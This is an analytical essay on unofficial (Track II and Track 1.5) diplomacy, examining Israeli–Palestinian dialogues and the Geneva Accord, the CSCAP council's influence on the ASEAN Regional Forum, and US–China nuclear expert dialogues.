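Only one of the four unofficial initiatives in Esra Çuhadar's 2009 study of water and Jerusalem affected the terms that officials negotiated. The four included a series of workshops for Israeli and Palestinian water experts, which the Israel/Palestine Center for Research and Information began in the early 1990s.

Çuhadar concluded that two conditions had to hold together before a dialogue could affect the terms. Çuhadar and Dayton restate them in their later article:

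- The organisers had to pass on their results symmetrically, so that ideas and people from the dialogue reached both delegations, and they had to stay in touch with the negotiators.
- The official teams and their leaders had to be open to information from outside.

The methods that worked best were visiting the official mediators, working closely with particular negotiators, and getting people from the dialogue into the official talks, often as advisers. Having influential participants was not enough by itself.

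A negotiator who first sees a proposal in the other side's papers will treat it as the other side's proposal. It therefore matters that both delegations include someone who helped write it, so that both know where it came from.

The official timetable helps to explain why water and Jerusalem offered such different opportunities. Water was on the official agenda early. In the interim agreement of September 1995, Israel recognised Palestinian water rights in the West Bank. The agreement left the extent of those rights to be settled later and set up a joint committee to manage supplies. The delegations needed hydrologists to negotiate these terms, and there were few to choose from, so experts from the unofficial meetings were obvious candidates.

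Officials did not discuss Jerusalem in substance until the Camp David summit of July 2000, according to *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2013), a review from the Israeli research institute INSS. Groups that worked on the city in the 1990s therefore had no official talks on it to inform. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem sent information to the American mediators before and during the summit. Çuhadar and Dayton report that the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations.

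So officials received these ideas and considered them. Negotiating positions also changed. The Palestinians arrived claiming all of East Jerusalem but, according to INSS, came to accept Israeli sovereignty over the Jewish neighbourhoods there. The summit still ended without an agreement, and sovereignty over the holy sites was one of the main reasons. Engineers can divide water by volume or produce more of it by desalination, but no workshop had a comparable solution for a site that both sides considered sacred and central to their claim to the city.

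### The 79 initiatives

For a broader study in 2012, Çuhadar and Dayton sorted their inventory of 79 initiatives by period, goal and type of participant. They also interviewed 19 organisers and held two workshops, each with ten more practitioners. They distinguished "outcome" initiatives, which aimed to produce ideas or texts for negotiators, from "relationship" initiatives, which aimed to build trust and understanding.

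| Period | Total | Outcome | Relationship | Elite participants | Grassroots participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Oslo | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Oslo to the second intifada (1993–2000) | 44 | 28 | 14 | 32 | 11 |
| After the second intifada began (2000–2004) | 25 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

A few initiatives had both goals or both kinds of participant, so some rows do not add up to the total.

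Organisers started roughly six initiatives a year both in the seven or so years before the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in 2000 and in the four or so years after. Çuhadar and Dayton describe a considerable fall in the number of initiatives after 2000, but the later period was shorter. What changed was the purpose of the initiatives. Once official talks had collapsed, there were no negotiators to write for, and the share of initiatives that aimed to produce something for them fell from 64 to 36 percent. Most of the new groups brought together students, teachers or villagers.

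Most of the organisers interviewed expected to influence policy by choosing the "right" participants, but had only a vague idea of what those people would do afterwards. They disagreed about who the right people were. One wanted only members of the elite, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third argued for journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton note that nobody had tested these beliefs. Few organisers coordinated with other groups, and some said competition for donors' money discouraged it.

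The study is a good guide to what organisers did and believed, but not to how often they succeeded, because it did not measure whether each of the 79 initiatives affected policy.

### Two drafts without a government

After Oslo, Beilin sponsored two more unofficial drafts. Comparing the three is useful because the main Israeli sponsor was the same.

The first came out of secret talks in Stockholm, where Hirschfeld and Pundak worked with two Palestinian academics on a final settlement. Allen and colleagues cite these talks as an example of close collaboration with senior officials, since people in the Israeli foreign ministry and the PLO were in touch with the teams. The group finished its draft on 31 October 1995. Four days later an Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin, before Beilin had shown him the draft. Peres, who succeeded Rabin, declined to adopt it, and Rabin might have rejected it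 too. Although the method and drafting team were much like Oslo's and the team had good access to both leaderships, the draft never became the basis of formal negotiations without the prime minister's support.

The second was the Geneva Accord of 2003. Beilin wrote it with Yasser Abed Rabbo, a former Palestinian minister, and a group that included other former ministers and a former chief of the Israeli army. It was far more detailed than the Oslo declaration and covered every question Oslo had postponed. It proposed two states, each with its capital in Jerusalem, and a border based on the 1967 lines with equal land swaps. The Palestinians would have sovereignty over the compound that Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif and Jews call the Temple Mount, and Israel would have sovereignty over the Western Wall. Israel would decide how many refugees to admit.

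Ariel Sharon's government condemned the accord. Arafat encouraged its drafters but did not adopt it as policy. The organisation behind the accord had worked mainly through insiders in the 1990s but then turned to building public support, as Çuhadar and Dayton describe. It also kept improving the text, publishing an annex on water in 2009 that it was still reviewing in 2014, at seminars described in The Hague Institute for Global Justice's *Water as a Permanent Status Issue*.

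Geneva was a better draft than Oslo, but Oslo was the one adopted. The Oslo draft was short and vague, and Singer thought it needed a great deal of repair. But Rabin and Arafat both wanted an agreement in 1993, and they could sign this one without giving up Jerusalem or settling the refugee question. Sharon did not want to negotiate on anything like Geneva's terms. Geneva's detail may even have made it harder to adopt, because opponents could attack the specific concessions made on each settled question. A detailed draft saves time for governments that have already decided to make a deal, and in 2003 neither side was ready to make one with the other.

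The accord did have some influence, though not the kind its drafters wanted. In October 2004 Sharon's adviser Dov Weissglas told the newspaper *Haaretz* that broad support for the Geneva initiative was one of the pressures behind Sharon's plan to withdraw from Gaza without an agreement, and that the plan would freeze the peace process. Weissglas had no reason to flatter the accord's drafters, so his account is fairly good evidence that it affected the government's thinking.

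### Choosing between access and independence

*Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) reports that Kelman and Christopher Mitchell both warned about the autonomy dilemma, the trade-off between access to officials and freedom to think. Kelman sought a balance between the two. He told Nicholasen that he wanted people with political influence but no official position, because someone from a foreign ministry "would be too constrained" and would worry that any remark might sound like policy.

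A mixed group of participants can be the best choice, as some invented numbers show. For a dialogue to matter, its members have to find a workable new idea and get it to someone with authority. Serving advisers might have a 10 percent chance of finding one and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of getting it to such a person, which gives 5 percent overall. Young academics might have a 40 percent chance of the first and a 10 percent chance of the second, or 4 percent overall. A mix of former officials, journalists and members of parliament, with a 30 percent chance of each, would have a 9 percent chance overall. Other numbers could favor the advisers or the academics. If the leaders already know what they want and need only a discreet messenger, the advisers are the better choice because new ideas hardly matter.

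The Oslo talks avoided part of the problem because the participants changed along the way. The academics explored terms while the government could still deny any part in the talks, and officials took over when the PLO needed commitments. This worked because Beilin could take the results to Peres, who could take them to Rabin, whereas most organisers have no such contact inside the government.

Participants can also lose their access to decision-makers. Beilin was deputy foreign minister in 1993, but by the time of the Geneva Accord he had lost his seat in parliament, and most of his contacts were out of power too. Nearly half of the practitioners Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about the "usual suspects", the same people who attended meeting after meeting and already favoured peace. Several wanted to bring in newer politicians and more extreme figures, much as Kaye advised for the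 regional workshops.

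## Expert councils attached to official forums: the Asia-Pacific

An expert council attached to an official forum depends less on any one person, because it sends papers to an organisation that keeps meeting whoever is in office. Yossi Beilin, by contrast, could get unofficial drafts to Israeli ministers only while he had colleagues in power. The best-known council, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), advises the ASEAN Regional Forum, a yearly security meeting that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has led since 1994. The forum's participants include the foreign ministers of China, Japan, Russia and the United States.

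### How the council works

Research institutes from ten countries founded CSCAP in Kuala Lumpur in June 1993. Its core was ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian strategic studies institutes that already advised ASEAN's ministers and senior officials. According to *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010), the founders loosely modelled CSCAP on an unofficial economic body whose studies had supported official trade talks. They wanted serving officials to attend in a private capacity, partly so that governments would take the results seriously. Many of CSCAP's meetings are therefore Track 1.5, although it calls itself a Track II body.

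A CSCAP paper starts in a small group of specialists, called a working group until the early 2000s and a study group since. CSCAP's steering committee approves the paper as a memorandum and sends it to the Forum. Officials who work on confidence-building measures may discuss it there, and senior officials decide what to recommend to the ministers. The Forum works by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. CSCAP issued 14 memoranda between 1994 and March 2009.

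### Proposals for a regional forum

ASEAN-ISIS sent ASEAN's leaders a set of proposals, *A Time for Initiative*, in June 1991. Jusuf Wanandi, an Indonesian member who later became one of CSCAP's first two co-chairs, was a leading advocate of discussing regional security at ASEAN's annual meetings with foreign ministers from outside Southeast Asia. ASEAN's leaders agreed to this in January 1992, and the ASEAN Regional Forum first met in July 1994.

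Governments were already moving the same way. Australia and Canada had proposed new regional security talks in 1990. In July 1991 Malaysia's prime minister urged ASEAN's foreign ministers to make the organisation relevant to "geo-strategy", according to their communiqué (ASEAN, 1991). The ministers agreed that their annual meetings with outside powers were a suitable place to deal with regional security. At one of these meetings later that month, Japan's foreign minister, Taro Nakayama, formally proposed a security dialogue. ASEAN objected, as *Reconstructing the Nakayama proposal 1991* (Afiatanti, 2014) describes, and Japan continued its diplomacy behind the scenes. In *The Kuala Lumpur Statement*, CSCAP's founders welcomed the steps governments had taken towards a forum.

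Some forum would therefore probably have existed by the mid-1990s without the institutes. The institutes may have made the idea easier for Southeast Asian governments to accept, since it came from their own advisers as well as from larger powers. But Nakayama, like the institutes, wanted to use the ASEAN meetings, so even the choice of format doesn't show whose proposal the leaders followed.

CSCAP's first memorandum, on regional security, went to the Forum's senior officials in April 1994. Ball, later a CSCAP co-chair, admits the officials gave it only perfunctory attention because they were busy with protocol and organisation. They treated a paper from the Australian government the same way, so CSCAP's unofficial status was probably not the reason.

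### Defining preventive diplomacy

In 1995 the ministers endorsed a three-stage plan for the Forum to move from confidence-building measures to preventive diplomacy and then to ways of resolving conflicts. According to *Diplomacy to Prevent What?* (2015), ASEAN took the term "preventive diplomacy" from a 1992 report by the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, though the UN had used it since the 1960s. Boutros-Ghali used it to mean action to stop disputes from arising, turning into conflicts or spreading. Many Asian governments worried that it would become an excuse to interfere in their internal affairs, so they needed to agree on its limits.

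A CSCAP working group took up the problem in October 1996. On 28 February 1999 it opened a workshop in Bangkok, timed to end the day before the Forum's officials met in the same city. About 80 people attended some or all of it, including representatives of 19 of the Forum's 22 members. Ralph Cossa, who co-chaired the workshop, writes in Pacific Forum CSIS's *Preventive Diplomacy* (2002) that specialists and officials first debated the subject off the record, and a few of the non-officials then drafted a definition and seven principles. The whole group, officials included, reviewed the draft and made small changes. When the text reached the Forum, many of the officials considering it had already helped to revise it.

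ASEAN published a version of the Forum's own paper in July 2000 (ASEAN, 2000). Ministers adopted the final text in Hanoi on 25 July 2001, nearly two and a half years after the Bangkok workshop.

The evidence that the wording came from CSCAP is unusually direct. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2001) acknowledged in its paper that the principles were "drawn mainly from discussions in CSCAP", an acknowledgment governments rarely make. The Forum's and CSCAP's texts also both require action to be "preventive, rather than curative". The definition's three aims are much weaker evidence, because both CSCAP and the Forum could have taken them from Boutros-Ghali.

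CSCAP and then the Forum made the concept narrower as the text developed:

| | CSCAP group's earlier definition | CSCAP draft, March 1999 | Forum text, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Individuals, governments and international bodies | Not specified | Sovereign states |
| Conflicts covered | Within and between states | Between states | Between states, restated as a principle |
| Consent of the parties | Invitation or consent | Request or consent | Request and clear consent |
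| Consensus among Forum members | Not required | Not required | Required, after extensive consultation |
| Aim once a conflict has begun | Limit its spread or recurrence, possibly with neutral peacekeepers | Limit violence, humanitarian problems and spread | Minimise its effect on the region |

The consensus rule in the Forum's text was the most important change because it allowed a government with no part in a dispute to block mediation that both disputing governments wanted. CSCAP's draft would have required only those two governments to agree.

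Some of the dilution happened before the Forum, when CSCAP removed conflicts within states and the possible use of peacekeepers with officials present. A few of the Forum's changes widened the concept. For example, ministers dropped CSCAP's requirement that a dispute be "severe", although the stricter rules on consent meant this had little practical effect.

The ministers adopted the paper only as a "snapshot" of a continuing discussion, and it created no legal obligations. Twelve years later, the ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) still described preventive diplomacy as "a delicate issue" for some participants. In July 2025 the ASEAN Regional Forum (2025) was still calling for further progress on it. The 2001 definition remains on ASEAN's website. CSCAP complained in a later memorandum, *Promoting Prospects for Mediation*, that the definition implied only states could act and so left out valuable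 work by others.

The Forum therefore clearly took up CSCAP's work, but the effect on policy was small. The Forum would probably have defined the term anyway, because ministers had made preventive diplomacy its second stage in 1995 and told officials to work on it in 1997 and 1999. CSCAP supplied much of the wording and probably saved officials some time. There is little sign that the text changed how governments in the region handle their disputes.

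### From informal contact to a regular place at meetings

The officials who received CSCAP's draft in March 1999 rejected a proposal for a formal link with the council and agreed only to promote informal ones, so CSCAP's most successful text reached the Forum without a formal link. The officials' presence at the workshop seems to have mattered more.

In May 2002, CSCAP's co-chairs sent the Forum a bolder, six-part plan that included stronger institutions, a larger role for defence officials and official recognition of CSCAP. The co-chairs wanted the Forum to help solve disputes as well as discuss them. Senior officials "noted" the plan and agreed to develop links with CSCAP, but did not adopt the rest.

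In July 2006 ministers approved guidelines for these links, set out in the ASEAN Regional Forum's *A Concept Paper on Enhancing Ties between Track I and Track II* (2006). Thai members of CSCAP had worked on the idea with their foreign ministry, which proposed it to the Forum. In March 2007 CSCAP representatives presented a report to the Forum's officials in Helsinki and stayed for the whole meeting. By May 2009 a co-chair was attending the senior officials' meeting. CSCAP could now be fairly sure that officials would receive its papers and hear someone explain them.

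Adoption of CSCAP's advice remained much less certain. In October 2007 a CSCAP study group recommended that the Forum write a vision statement with benchmarks for its progress, and ministers adopted a vision statement in July 2009. The Forum's support unit also commissioned two CSCAP member institutes to study preventive diplomacy. They delivered the study in April 2008, and ministers adopted a work plan on preventive diplomacy in 2011. CSCAP may have influenced both documents, but the timing alone is weak evidence because organisations like the Forum write many such plans.

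The Forum has more readily adopted ideas that commit governments to very little. It adopted a register of experts and eminent persons, which CSCAP workshops had also recommended. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *List of ARF EEPs* (2026) includes the chairman of CSCAP's Indian committee alongside serving North Korean diplomats. The Forum has not created a regional risk reduction centre, which would have had staff to collect information and warn of crises. Ministers raised that idea in 1995, and a CSCAP working group supported it in 2002.

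The register also gives the Forum its own advisers. When ministers reviewed the year's activities in July 2025, they credited the registered experts with helping to develop proposals to revitalise the Forum, and did not mention CSCAP. They also complained that the organisers of the Forum's own meetings were submitting too few reports and that unfinished activities were piling up. Given these problems with its own work, the Forum may not do much with a council's papers.

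### Political openings and experts' efforts

David Capie's *When Does Track Two Matter?* (2010) is the best-known sceptical study of ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP. He used interviews, documents and observation of meetings, and found little evidence for strong claims about the two networks' influence. He argues their influence depends on political openings as well as the experts' efforts. If governments are content with existing policy, even a well-connected network with a good proposal will achieve little. Preparation still matters because an opening may pass before anyone has a proposal ready.

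*Track 2 Security Dialogue in the Asia-Pacific* (Ball, Milner and Taylor 2006) takes a more favourable view of the region's unofficial dialogues. Taylor and Milner give one argument for this view in Ball and Kwa's volume. The region had very few multilateral security meetings when CSCAP began, but by 2010 it had so many that CSCAP struggled for attention. They suggest that CSCAP's own success might be the reason. But the end of the Cold War also made official meetings easier to arrange, so CSCAP did not necessarily cause the increase. Ball's involvement in CSCAP is another reason for caution. *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (Simon 2001), which drew on interviews with members of both bodies, reached a more moderate conclusion. It found some support for the idea that CSCAP helped with innovation, early warning and building consensus.

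The contrast between the early 1990s and 2002 supports Capie's argument. Many of the same institutes offered proposals on both occasions. They had better access to officials by 2002, but they had far more success in the early 1990s, when several governments were already looking for a new forum. The comparison is imperfect because in 2002 the institutes asked governments to accept more than regular meetings.

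Preventive diplomacy fits Capie's argument less neatly. Governments were divided and did not generally want a new policy, yet CSCAP still supplied much of an official text because ministers had already asked for work on the subject. Such a request may be enough to get an unofficial group's wording adopted, but changing what governments do requires wider demand for a new policy.

Capie's argument would be circular if researchers identified openings only by looking for proposals that succeeded. The ministers' 1991 communiqué and 1995 plan help avoid this, since both record what governments wanted before the later decisions.

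CSCAP is still active. In September 2025, 23 experts from 11 of its member committees met in Seoul to discuss nuclear proliferation and disarmament, according to Pacific Forum's *2026 CSCAP Study Group on Nonproliferation and Disarmament in the Asia Pacific*. Their attendance doesn't show that they influenced governments. The introduction to CSCAP's *Regional Security Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that smaller coalitions of states have multiplied, partly because existing institutions have limits. If governments handle more security matters through these coalitions, a place at the Forum's meetings will matter less.

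### The cost in independence

CSCAP's leaders decided in 1995 to tailor all its work to the Forum's needs. That made its papers more useful to officials but also gave officials a large say in what CSCAP studied. Simon found that the specialists tended to limit themselves to ideas they thought governments would accept. Cossa concedes that closeness to officials may make CSCAP's advice less bold, but thinks it also makes the advice more likely to be used.

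The wish for a link with the Forum also affected CSCAP's membership. China insisted that any unofficial activity the Forum recognised should include all the Forum's members, so CSCAP could not advise the Forum effectively without China. China joined in December 1996, after CSCAP had agreed on conditions for Taiwanese participation. The first Taiwanese attended a working group two years later. Some member committees are very close to their governments, and Russia's was the foreign ministry itself.

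Herman Kraft, a Philippine political scientist, argued in 2000 that the blurred line between officials and experts had weakened the experts' capacity for critical thought. He thought the most interesting ideas on security were by then coming from non-governmental organisations outside these networks, and suggested that CSCAP and ASEAN-ISIS could regain some independence by working with them. But officials might then be less willing to attend, and CSCAP would lose their early involvement, which helped its 1999 draft succeed.

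## Learning what the other side means: US–China nuclear dialogues

When American and Chinese experts began meeting regularly in 2004 to discuss nuclear weapons, each side first had to find out what the other meant by words they both used. The talks led to no agreement between their governments, and the American sponsor stopped funding them after 15 years. Most of the participants who have written about the meetings still think they were worthwhile because of what each side learned.

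This route to influence transfers information and vocabulary. A participant learns something, such as why Chinese officers dislike a particular phrase, and tells officials at home. Those officials can then interpret the other government's statements more accurately or word their own more carefully. They don't need the other government's consent, so this route can work when relations are too poor for negotiation. Its effects are hard to observe because officials rarely announce that they have corrected a mistaken belief. Officials can also learn a great deal about a rival without changing any decision.

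### Words with two meanings

The word "deterrence" was one of the first problems. To Chinese participants it suggested blackmail, or using threats to force someone to act. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that the Chinese looked alarmed when an American spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence".

Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese took it to cover the whole distribution of power between the two countries. An American who called for stability could therefore seem to be asking China to stop rising.

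"Parity" could mislead in a similar way. Roberts reports in *Taking Stock* (2020) that the Chinese military's official dictionary defines it as a state in which each side is vulnerable to the other, however many weapons each has. A Chinese officer who said China wanted parity might mean a few dozen missiles that could survive an attack, while an American listener would probably think of thousands of warheads.

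Repeated translation obscured the meaning of some terms. In *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V*, Glosny and Twomey (2010) describe how Chinese analysts had translated American terms from the 1950s to understand US doctrine. When Chinese experts then used a term such as "escalation control" with Americans, they could miss part of its original meaning.

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that participants needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of such basic concepts. That was nearly a third of the time the series lasted.

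### The Beijing and Hawaii meetings

The main series grew out of an informal roundtable on nuclear issues that Bates Gill, an American China specialist, held in Beijing in 2002. Gill and other participants then lobbied Washington for regular talks. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. His department agreed to pay through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii.

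Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, did most of the organising on the American side. Their main Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the military, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has ties to the foreign ministry.

The meetings became more official as they grew. The first in Beijing had 29 participants, according to Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter of Roberts's volume. From 2009 attendance rose to more than 80, including serving officers, diplomats and weapons scientists, all in a private capacity. By then the series was clearly Track 1.5. Officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles at first sat silently along the back wall, but later moved to the table and presented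 papers.

Disputes over Taiwan lowered attendance but seldom stopped a meeting. China froze military contacts after an American arms sale to Taiwan in early 2010 and sent a lower-ranking delegation than usual to the meeting in Hawaii that May. The delegation included one serving general or admiral, two retired officers, and five civilian analysts and scholars. Glosny and Twomey still found the discussion unusually open.

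The series broke down as US–China relations worsened. The Chinese side postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's procurement department. No officers from the missile force came to Hawaii in 2019. Yao adds that Chinese participants were having more trouble getting visas, and that several had been harassed at American airports. The American side suspended the talks in 2019, gave its partners until March 2020 to reschedule a Beijing meeting, and then ended the series.

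### The scientists' glossary

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have held separate talks with Chinese scientists since 1988. Hu Side, a former head of the organisation that develops China's nuclear weapons, led the Chinese group for many years. These Track II talks were still going on when Yao wrote in 2020. They outlasted official exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which Washington ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

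In 2006 the two groups began to write a bilingual glossary. Small teams exchanged drafts by email, met in Beijing to settle difficult entries and sent the text to outside experts in both countries (Wheeler 2014, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*). The groups published the glossary, which had about 1,000 terms, in Washington and Beijing in 2008.

Most definitions are only about a sentence long, which is enough for a reactor part but not for "deterrence". The organisers of the 2010 Hawaii meeting instead asked small groups to discuss a dozen terms without agreeing on definitions. Participants dismissed some terms from their own governments' documents as unimportant. An official glossary would not include this information, which is useful when reading those documents.

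The scientists' glossary probably influenced an official one. In 2009 the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) began meeting regularly. China led their working group on nuclear terms, and the five governments published a glossary in 2015. According to Wheeler, Chinese participants told Americans several times that the scientists' project and the discussions of definitions in Beijing and Hawaii had made China willing to lead the group.

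The claim is specific and fits the dates. But the Chinese speakers may have been polite to their American partners, and their government had another reason to volunteer, since leading work on a glossary let China contribute to the five-power meetings without disclosing anything about its arsenal. The earlier project probably made the task easier and China somewhat readier to accept it. This is the best evidence of uptake from any of the US–China nuclear dialogues, although the official glossary does not limit any country's weapons.

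Despite shared definitions, experts still disagreed about key terms, and even American official documents had never defined "strategic stability", as Santoro (2022) points out in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*.

### What the participants learned

The Americans learned why one of their standard assurances had failed. US officials had long told China that American missile defences could not stop the large attacks that Russia and China could launch. Chinese experts explained that China had no plan for a large attack. It intended to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and a small defence might be able to stop those.

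Chinese presentations also showed the Americans that advanced versions of the SM-3, an interceptor carried by US warships, could threaten China's ability to retaliate if the ships were near the US coast. The US Navy did not normally expect to keep such ships there, so few of the Americans had thought about how this would look to China.

Both sides learned more about no first use, China's promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Yao writes that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, though they still doubted China would keep to it in an extreme crisis. The Chinese learned that America's refusal to make the same promise did not mean it planned to strike first. According to Wheeler, by 2014 Chinese participants were pressing the Americans on this less often.

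Americans sometimes saw Chinese experts disagree with one another. In 2008 Chinese participants described a high-level review of whether to keep China's no-first-use policy, drop it or add conditions to it. They said Party leaders had decided to improve the quality of China's forces first, because a large increase in numbers would contradict the country's "peaceful rise". Americans could not easily have learned this from Chinese publications, but they had no way to check it.

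In a discussion of war over Taiwan, each side expected the other to face the decision to use nuclear weapons first. Each also thought it cared more about the outcome and that its threats would therefore be more believable. If both governments held these views in a real crisis, each might keep going, expecting the other to back down. The participants identified this danger but found no way to remove it.

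The unofficial setting was most useful on the question of mutual vulnerability. Chinese participants repeatedly asked the United States to accept that China could always retaliate against it. Senior American participants replied that this was already an "objective fact", but no president could say so to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan. An official speaking for the US government could not have given that answer without making the admission that the president had to avoid.

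### What reached officials

On the American side, there is good evidence that the information reached the right people. The organisers consulted the State and Defense departments before each meeting, and afterwards briefed officials in Washington and the staffs of the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear weapons. Many officials also attended the meetings.

Some people also moved from the dialogues into government. Brad Roberts, who took part in most of the Beijing and Hawaii meetings, was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. During that time, the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, made strategic stability with China a goal. Anne Harrington, who helped run the glossary project as director of the National Academies committee, took charge of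 nonproliferation in 2010 at the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Both probably used what they had learned, but their careers don't show that US policy would have been different without the dialogues.

Roberts gives reason to doubt it. He lists informing US policy among the dialogue's successes, but in the same chapter he writes that American policy had "not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings". For example, Washington did not change its assurances on missile defence after Chinese experts explained why those assurances didn't work. Roberts thinks the dialogue succeeded overall, and he had held the relevant post, so he had little reason to invent this failure.

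Much less is known about the Chinese side. The China Foundation arranged for visiting Americans to meet senior generals and Dai Bingguo, a leading diplomat. Chinese participants said they helped their leaders understand American policy. But Washington cared most about starting official nuclear talks. China's experts seem to have unanimously advised the Party to accept, and it refused. One expert told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". The government chose and supervised these delegates, so they may have exaggerated their support for official talks to please their hosts. If they were telling the truth, they had access to decision-makers but little influence on this question.

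### Judging their own work

Nearly all the assessments come from people with a stake in the dialogues. Santoro organised many of the meetings, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, attended several. The agency that paid for the series also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review. Roberts, Yao and Li Bin, a Tsinghua University professor who had worked at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, were all participants. Wheeler comes closest to an outsider. He wrote for a congressionally mandated assessment of China's nuclear programme, but his employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had helped organise the early Beijing meetings.

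| Assessment | What participants learned | What reached officials | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | Modest knowledge that built up slowly | Briefings to US civilian and military staffs | Follow-up between meetings; learning what China wanted to hide |
| Roberts | The logic of China's strategy and some of its internal debates | Context for both governments and quicker learning by new US appointees | Starting official talks; agreeing on the main risks |
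| Yao | Each side's terms and its reasons for its policy on first use | Better advice to both governments | Settling disputes over missile defence and US protection of allies |
| Li | Each side's worries about the other's weapons | Some agreement among experts; no specific effect on policy named | Keeping the talks going when suspicion grew |
| Santoro and Gromoll | Rare information on Chinese thinking and early signs of new grievances | Regular reports to the State and Defense departments | Persuading China to begin official talks |
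| Santoro | Where the two sides agreed and differed | Probably impossible to measure | Moving from explaining problems to solving them |

These accounts agree on most of the facts, but this adds little confidence because the authors attended the same meetings and read one another's reports. Their disagreements are more informative. Yao lists artificial intelligence, cyber operations, space and hypersonic weapons among the topics discussed after 2009, while Li writes that new technologies other than missile defence received little or no attention. Both could be right if these subjects were on the agenda but got little time.

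They also disagree about who gained more. Some American experts thought that China had used the meetings to learn how to criticise US policy more effectively. Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what Americans explained was already public, whereas China published so little that even small disclosures were valuable. They call the dialogue a "win-win". Santoro still held that view in 2022, while describing the dialogue's real impact as unknown and most probably unknowable. Those two judgements are compatible if "win" means that each side learned something, but harder to reconcile if it means that either country became safer.

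In 2020, after the meetings had stopped, the Trump administration publicly pressed China to join nuclear arms negotiations with Russia. Li points out that the counting rules in the existing US–Russian treaty could not apply to China's forces, and that American officials offered no alternative. He thinks experts should have discussed possible rules first. This might have produced a better proposal, but China would probably still have declined, because it had consistently refused to join such negotiations while its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

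### The attempt to reach official talks

The American organisers wanted the dialogue to lead to official (Track I) talks on nuclear weapons. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao had agreed in 2006 to begin them. The two defence ministries held one experts' meeting in April 2008, but China postponed the next after an American arms sale to Taiwan. The Obama administration renewed the invitation in about 2011. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend accepting, and the organisers prepared to draft an agenda. But Beijing continued to say that conditions were not "ripe", without explaining what would make them so.

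The unofficial dialogue may have made it easier for China to refuse official talks. Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the existing meetings worked so well. In 2010 Washington tried to reserve a detailed briefing on its new Nuclear Posture Review for an official meeting. China declined the briefing, but its experts heard Americans discuss the review in Hawaii that May, before Beijing had settled its formal response. US officials warned for years that Track 1.5 could not replace Track I, and ending the dialogue was partly meant to make that warning believable.

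Ending the dialogue didn't bring China into official talks. American and Chinese arms-control officials didn't meet until 6 November 2023, in Washington, more than three years later. This is some evidence that the unofficial meetings had not been the main obstacle, although relations were deteriorating and the pandemic had stopped most travel. The dialogue is also unlikely to have caused the 2023 talks, since it had been inactive for four years. The officials met nine days before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held a summit in California, and the two governments' effort to improve relations before that summit explains the timing much better.

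The official talks soon stalled. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told Congress that China had not responded to the American proposals for reducing nuclear risks. In July China announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, the same reason it had given for postponing the follow-up to the 2008 meeting.

Meanwhile, Santoro had revived the unofficial discussions. *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that about six American scholars and former officials met Chinese analysts, several of them retired officers, for two days in Shanghai in March 2024. The State Department knew of the meeting but sent nobody. The Chinese delegates said that China could win a war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons, still held to its no-first-use policy,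 and did not want nuclear parity with the United States. They would not discuss the details of China's nuclear build-up. Santoro summarised their message as "business as usual".

The US government was due to receive a report on the meeting, so the reassurance probably reached officials. But retired officers could not commit China to it, and the Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal had grown by more than 20 percent between 2021 and 2023. Officials would have had good reason to treat the reassurance mainly as evidence of what China wanted Americans to believe.

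### Unofficial dialogues and the 2026 summit

Other groups have continued the unofficial work. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard University and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a Track II dialogue on strategic stability. The American delegation met US embassy staff in Beijing and later briefed two State Department offices (Peach, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, 2026). Participants suggested measures such as notice of missile launches and talks on managing incidents at sea and in space.

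The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, runs a dialogue on "fail-safe" measures, the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States reviewed its own safeguards in 1990–1992 and again in 2022–2024, and NTI and its partners want China and other nuclear powers to do the same. This proposal does not depend on official talks, because a government could review its safeguards without negotiating with anyone or publishing the results.

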